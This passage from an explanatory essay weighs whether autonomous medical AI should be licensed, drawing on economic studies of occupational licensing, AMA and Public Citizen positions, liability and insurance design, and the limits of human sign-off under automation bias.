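A stricter licensing law could increase harm. FindLaw notes that if licensing pushes enough people towards home remedies or the black market, the average quality of what they get can fall. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an unlicensed chatbot one question, and 6% of them, or 60, get harmful advice. After a strict law passes, 600 of them use licensed systems that give harmful advice 2% of the time. The other 400 can't afford those systems and turn to obscure tools that give harmful advice 15% of the time. The number of people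 harmed then rises from 60 to 72, with 12 using licensed systems and 60 using the obscure tools. Regulators would need to know how many people would switch to worse tools, as well as how good the licensed ones are.

Whether licensing AI widens or narrows access depends on what the law already allows. Software generally isn't allowed to prescribe on its own, so a licence to prescribe would give patients a new option. But anyone can already ask a chatbot what a rash might be, and requiring a licence for that would restrict what people can do now. Supporters who say licensing widens access are usually thinking of prescribing, while economists who say it narrows access are usually thinking of work that people could otherwise do freely.

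Some nurses and doctors dispute the argument about access for other reasons. *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from AFT, a US union whose members include nurses, quotes Vicky Byrd of the Montana Nurses Association, who says AI would give hospitals another reason not to invest in safe staffing, especially in rural areas. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, predicts that fewer doctors will choose primary care if hospitals move those visits to AI. These forecasts about budgets and careers could come true even if the AI got a perfect exam score, but they don't address the needs of patients who have nobody to see this year. A legislature could respond to both concerns by licensing the system only while the shortage lasts and continuing to pay for recruitment.

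Massey also doubts that AI would save money, since its makers could design it to bill as much as possible for each visit. The Cicero Institute expects savings because the law it proposes would by default pay AI providers for keeping patients healthy. Providers paid this way would have no reason to order unnecessary tests, but they would have a reason to avoid very sick patients, so somebody would have to watch for that.

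Other objections concern the relationship between doctor and patient. In *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard, who chairs a technology committee at the Texas Medical Association, warns that letting autonomous systems replace a physician's decisions would break down that relationship. Massey describes a visit in which he realised that a patient's dementia had progressed further than anyone had recognised and that the patient had missed several appointments. He brought the patient back within weeks and began arranging support. Software could flag the missed appointments, but the patient also needed someone who noticed the decline and kept following up. This is a good reason to keep dementia care out of an AI's scope of practice, but a much weaker reason to forbid an AI to renew a prescription for a cholesterol drug.

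### Higher prices and protected incumbents

Milton Friedman made the best-known case against medical licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that members of a profession care far more about its entry rules than their customers do, because their whole income depends on the profession. They therefore end up controlling the rules and can limit entry and raise fees in the name of quality. He would have replaced licensing with certification, so that patients could see who was qualified and choose for themselves.

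Economists have since measured some of these effects. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used the fact that states differ in which occupations they license. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, and Wisconsin doesn't. They used national survey data on workers' licences, collected since 2015, to find occupations in which the share of a state's workers with a licence was unusually high or low for that occupation and that state, and then compared wages, hours and employment. The method assumes that the differences between states are more or less arbitrary. If Minnesota licensed dental assistants because it had a particular problem with them, the comparison could mislead.

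Kleiner and Soltas estimate that fully licensing an occupation raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. Prices also rise, though consumers value the licensed work more, which offsets about 80% of the increase. The total benefit to workers and consumers from the occupation falls by about 12%. Workers bear about 70% of that loss, because higher wages make up for only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

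Critics of licensing can't assume these figures hold for doctors, because every US state licenses doctors and lawyers, and Kleiner and Soltas call their main results uninformative about both. Extrapolating beyond their data, they estimated that licensing would raise what consumers are willing to pay in such occupations by about 50%, enough to make it worthwhile. Their model measures quality by what consumers will pay and leaves out consumers' mistakes and harm to third parties, both of which are important in medicine. A patient may trust a bad chatbot, and an unnecessary antibiotic can encourage resistant bacteria that infect someone else.

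Licensing AI would also cause a different kind of loss. In the study, the largest loss is the time people spend in training before they can work, which doesn't apply to software. Companies would instead pay for tests and wait for approval, and patients would get the product later.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen more or less assumed that licensing protects consumers when they began studying skilled professions, but they found the opposite in their model (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018). In that model, minimum standards hurt consumers more by reducing the supply of skill than they help by excluding charlatans. Leland's model gives a different answer because it assumes that different sellers leave the market, so a regulator would have to find out which sellers actually leave.

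### Who would write the standard

Suppose the 20 best advisers in the example above set the floor. With a floor of 34, they earn about $10 an hour more than they could elsewhere. Raising it to 80 increases that gain to $45 but cuts the total benefit from about $2,200 to $900. They could sincerely describe the higher floor as protection for patients. Leland concluded that a profession setting its own standard would probably set it too high.

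Doctors have a similar interest in the rules for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution for the AMA's private practice section, Tyroch (2026) asks the AMA to write model laws that would stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and would forbid the Federation of State Medical Boards to enable independent licences for AI "providers". Existing AMA policy, which the resolution reproduces, generally calls for a "qualified human" in medical decisions and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Under that definition, an experienced pharmacist wouldn't qualify, even to check whether two drugs interact. The policy also says that medical specialty societies should set the standards for AI in their own fields.

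The doctors may still be right about safety. They know more than most people about how treatment fails, and a rule can protect both patients and incomes. One way to judge such a rule is to check whether it states what evidence would change it. If doctors must review every prescription only until a system reaches a published error rate, a good system can eventually prescribe without review, but the bans on AI therapy in Illinois and Nevada include no such test.

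AI companies also have an interest in the rules, which can lead them to favor either weak or strict ones. A start-up with a mediocre product benefits from a low minimum standard, while a large company may prefer an expensive exam because it can spread the cost over more patients. If testing costs $10 million, a company with ten million patients pays $1 per patient, and one with 10,000 patients pays $1,000. The large company could publicly support rigorous standards and face less competition as a result. Charging small companies less for the exam, or paying for it with public money, would reduce this advantage without lowering the pass mark.

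The Cicero bill is meant to keep doctors from capturing the regulators. It would require regulators to use the least burdensome rule that addresses a specific, documented risk, and AFT reports that it would outlaw rules that protect health professions' "professional boundaries" or market share. Nurses fear that hospitals could use this wording to challenge staffing requirements. A minimum number of nurses per ward protects both patients and nurses' jobs, and a court would struggle to decide which purpose counts. The ban would also not prevent a standard that favors one large AI company.

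### What a licence would lead patients to expect

The consumer group Public Citizen and ten other organisations have asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to urge its members to oppose AI prescription renewals until further review. Their letter, *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, objects to terms such as "AI doctor" and "medical-grade AI", which may lead patients to believe that the software has a licence, professional judgement and a duty to put their interests first (a fiduciary duty).

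The letter points out that no software holds a medical licence. Legislators could change that, but an official licence might make the confusion worse, because the state would appear to endorse the comparison with a doctor. Patients might tell the system either more or less than they would tell a search engine, depending on what they thought the licence guaranteed.

The best reply is to place the missing duties on the company. A statute could require it to put patients' interests ahead of its own revenue, keep their information confidential and tell them about errors, and penalise it for failing to do so. Judgement is harder to supply by statute. The law could also keep the word "licence" out of anything patients see and require a notice that states plainly what the system may do. Researchers could cheaply test whether the problem is real by asking a few hundred patients what they think the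 notice means.

Medical boards may also be poorly suited to examining software. Rittenberg and colleagues say it is unclear whether licensing authorities could develop the expertise, and they expect that a central regulator would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before release. Public Citizen, by contrast, worries that technology officials without medical expertise will overrule the boards. But boards already rely on a national exam they don't write themselves, the USMLE, and decide what to do with the result. They could do the same with AI if somebody built a suitable exam, though they would still need enough technical staff to investigate complaints.

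### Who pays when the system is wrong

Suppose an AI system renews a drug that the patient's failing kidneys can no longer clear, and the patient is badly hurt. If a doctor had approved the renewal, the patient would normally sue for malpractice and try to prove that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care. If the law treats the AI as a product, the patient may instead claim that it was defective. Licensing the AI could turn the case into a malpractice claim, but software has no money, so the licensing statute would still have to name a person or company to pay.

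On 29 October 2026, the AMA published its position on who is responsible when clinical AI goes wrong (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the system's design and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

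In the kidney patient's case, this would mean finding out who could have prevented the injury. That would be the developer if the software misread a blood test, or the hospital if it had disconnected the feed of laboratory results. A doctor who saw a clear warning and approved the renewal anyway would be responsible for that decision. Under existing AMA policy, an organisation that requires doctors to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear all the resulting liability.

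Dividing liability according to what each party controls gives each a reason to fix its own problems. But the patient may face three defendants who blame one another, and may not have the records to show which is right. Public Citizen complains that some vendors reserve broad contractual protections while patients face substantial barriers to getting records. A legislature could make the licensed company compensate the patient first and then let it recover money from the hospital or the doctor. The patient would then have only one claim to prove, and the company, hospital and doctor, who have the logs and lawyers, would argue among themselves over how much each owes.

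Contracts can also undo this division of liability. An indemnification clause makes one party cover another's losses, so a developer that loses in court might recover the money from the hospital. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets vendors' clauses of this kind. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, observes that vendors may resist giving broad indemnities themselves. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The developer of an autonomous system couldn't rely on such a clause so easily, since no doctor makes the final decision.

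In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient even though they used it as intended. That is fair to a doctor who could not have spotted the error. But if approving the AI's recommendation counts as intended use, a doctor who approves everything unread might also be protected. Existing AMA policy sets a better limit, protecting physicians who neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about the technology. Legislators could also limit protection to doctors who reviewed the case.

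### Damages caps and insurance

Many US states limit what a malpractice victim can recover for pain and suffering. Doctors' groups have long defended these caps as a way to keep insurance affordable and doctors in practice. The caps might also protect a licensed AI company, depending on how a state's statute defines a healthcare provider, and this could save the company a great deal of money.

Suppose a fault in an AI system will cause 20 patients $1 million each in pain and suffering, and correcting it would cost $10 million. A company that expects to pay $20 million in damages will correct it. If the law caps these damages at $250,000 per patient, the company expects to pay $5 million and saves money by leaving the fault alone. Doctors rarely face such a choice, because one doctor's decision rarely injures 20 people in the same way. A legislature that wants AI companies to carry a provider's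 duties could therefore deny them the cap on damages that providers get, at least for faults the companies knew about.

The AMA and the Cicero Institute disagree about most of this subject, but both want the companies behind autonomous medical AI to carry liability insurance. Insurance would compensate injured patients and might also discipline companies. An insurer can charge more for a system with a bad record, demand a retest before renewing the policy, or refuse cover. If the law makes insurance compulsory, a company that can't get cover has to close the service. Unlike a licensing board, an insurer also loses its own money when it is too lenient.

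Shared errors make this cover hard to sell. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with a condition that 2% of doctors always miss, suppose each missed case costs $500,000. The doctors' insurers would pay about $100 million in total, and rarely much more than $115 million. The single model's insurer would pay the same on average, but it would have a 2% chance of owing $5 billion and would otherwise owe nothing. Few insurers would accept that risk without a limit. If the model missed the condition, a policy limited to $50 million would pay each patient $5,000.

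The required insurance cover would therefore have to rise with the number of patients a system treats, which would also encourage companies to expand gradually. Premiums also don't reflect injuries that nobody traces to the AI, because insurers react to claims, and a new product has no claims history. Insurance is therefore useful alongside monitoring by a public authority but would replace it poorly.

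### The alternatives compared

A state could regulate the same system without giving it a licence.

| Approach | Evidence before use | Checks afterwards | Who answers for harm | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the AI system | Exam and supervised cases | Retests, complaints, suspension | Whoever the statute names | Could allow protected acts without a doctor |
| Device approval | Evidence for a stated use | Problem reports, review of major changes | Mainly the maker, unless a doctor made the final decision | Allows sale, but not practice |
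| Licence for the company | Checks on owners and insurance, plus any tests the law adds | Inspection, fines, loss of the licence | The company | Could allow protected acts without a doctor |
| Private certification | Whatever the certifier requires | The certifier can withdraw its mark | The same people as without it | Leaves uncertified systems available |
| Human sign-off on each case | The reviewer's own licence | A person reviews every decision | The reviewer, and perhaps the developer | Limited by reviewers' time |

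The FDA has experienced staff and an established procedure for approving devices, and the AMA supports risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. But much of the AI in healthcare doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, so device approval doesn't cover it.

Private certification costs the public least and lets patients choose. It suits general health information, where the law already allows chatbots to operate. It can't authorise a system to prescribe, and a certifier that depends on fees from AI companies may hesitate to fail their systems. Hospitals and insurers could strengthen certification by refusing to use or cover uncertified products, though this wouldn't protect someone using a chatbot at home.

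Licensing the company would still require a test of its system, which device approval could provide. Human sign-off is the easiest safeguard to adopt, because it needs no new authority or exam, and most professional groups prefer it.

### Why human sign-off weakens with volume

A doctor who spends four minutes on each AI recommendation can review 120 in an eight-hour day. If the AI makes 2,400 recommendations a day and the company hires nobody, the doctor has 12 seconds for each. Hiring 19 more doctors would restore the four minutes but remove much of the saving that led the company to use AI. Public Citizen warns that pressure to approve quickly in busy settings can turn supervision into "rubber-stamp approval".

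Reviewers may also become less attentive as the system improves. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. In one trial, a model's wrong advice made physicians less accurate. Suppose a system makes errors in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of them, so that 1% of patients receive a wrong decision. The system then improves until it errs in only 1% of cases, but after hundreds of correct recommendations, the reviewer catches just 20% of the errors. The system now makes one-fifth as many errors, but the share of patients who receive a wrong decision has fallen only from 1% to 0.8%.

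The reviewer's skill may decline too. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that over 80% of physicians said they used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and 88% were concerned about losing skills. The survey didn't test anyone's skill. Still, a doctor who hasn't calculated a drug dose unaided for five years is less able to notice a wrong one, and AMA policy requires reviewers to be able to do the work without AI.

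Public Citizen wants boards to require records of when clinicians override the AI. These would show if a doctor never disagrees with it, but a low override rate can mean either that the system is very good or that the reviewer is inattentive. To find out which, a clinic could mix invented cases with known errors in with the real ones and count how many errors the reviewer catches. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. With 50 planted errors, the clinic could distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 20%, and could give the second reviewer fewer cases per hour.
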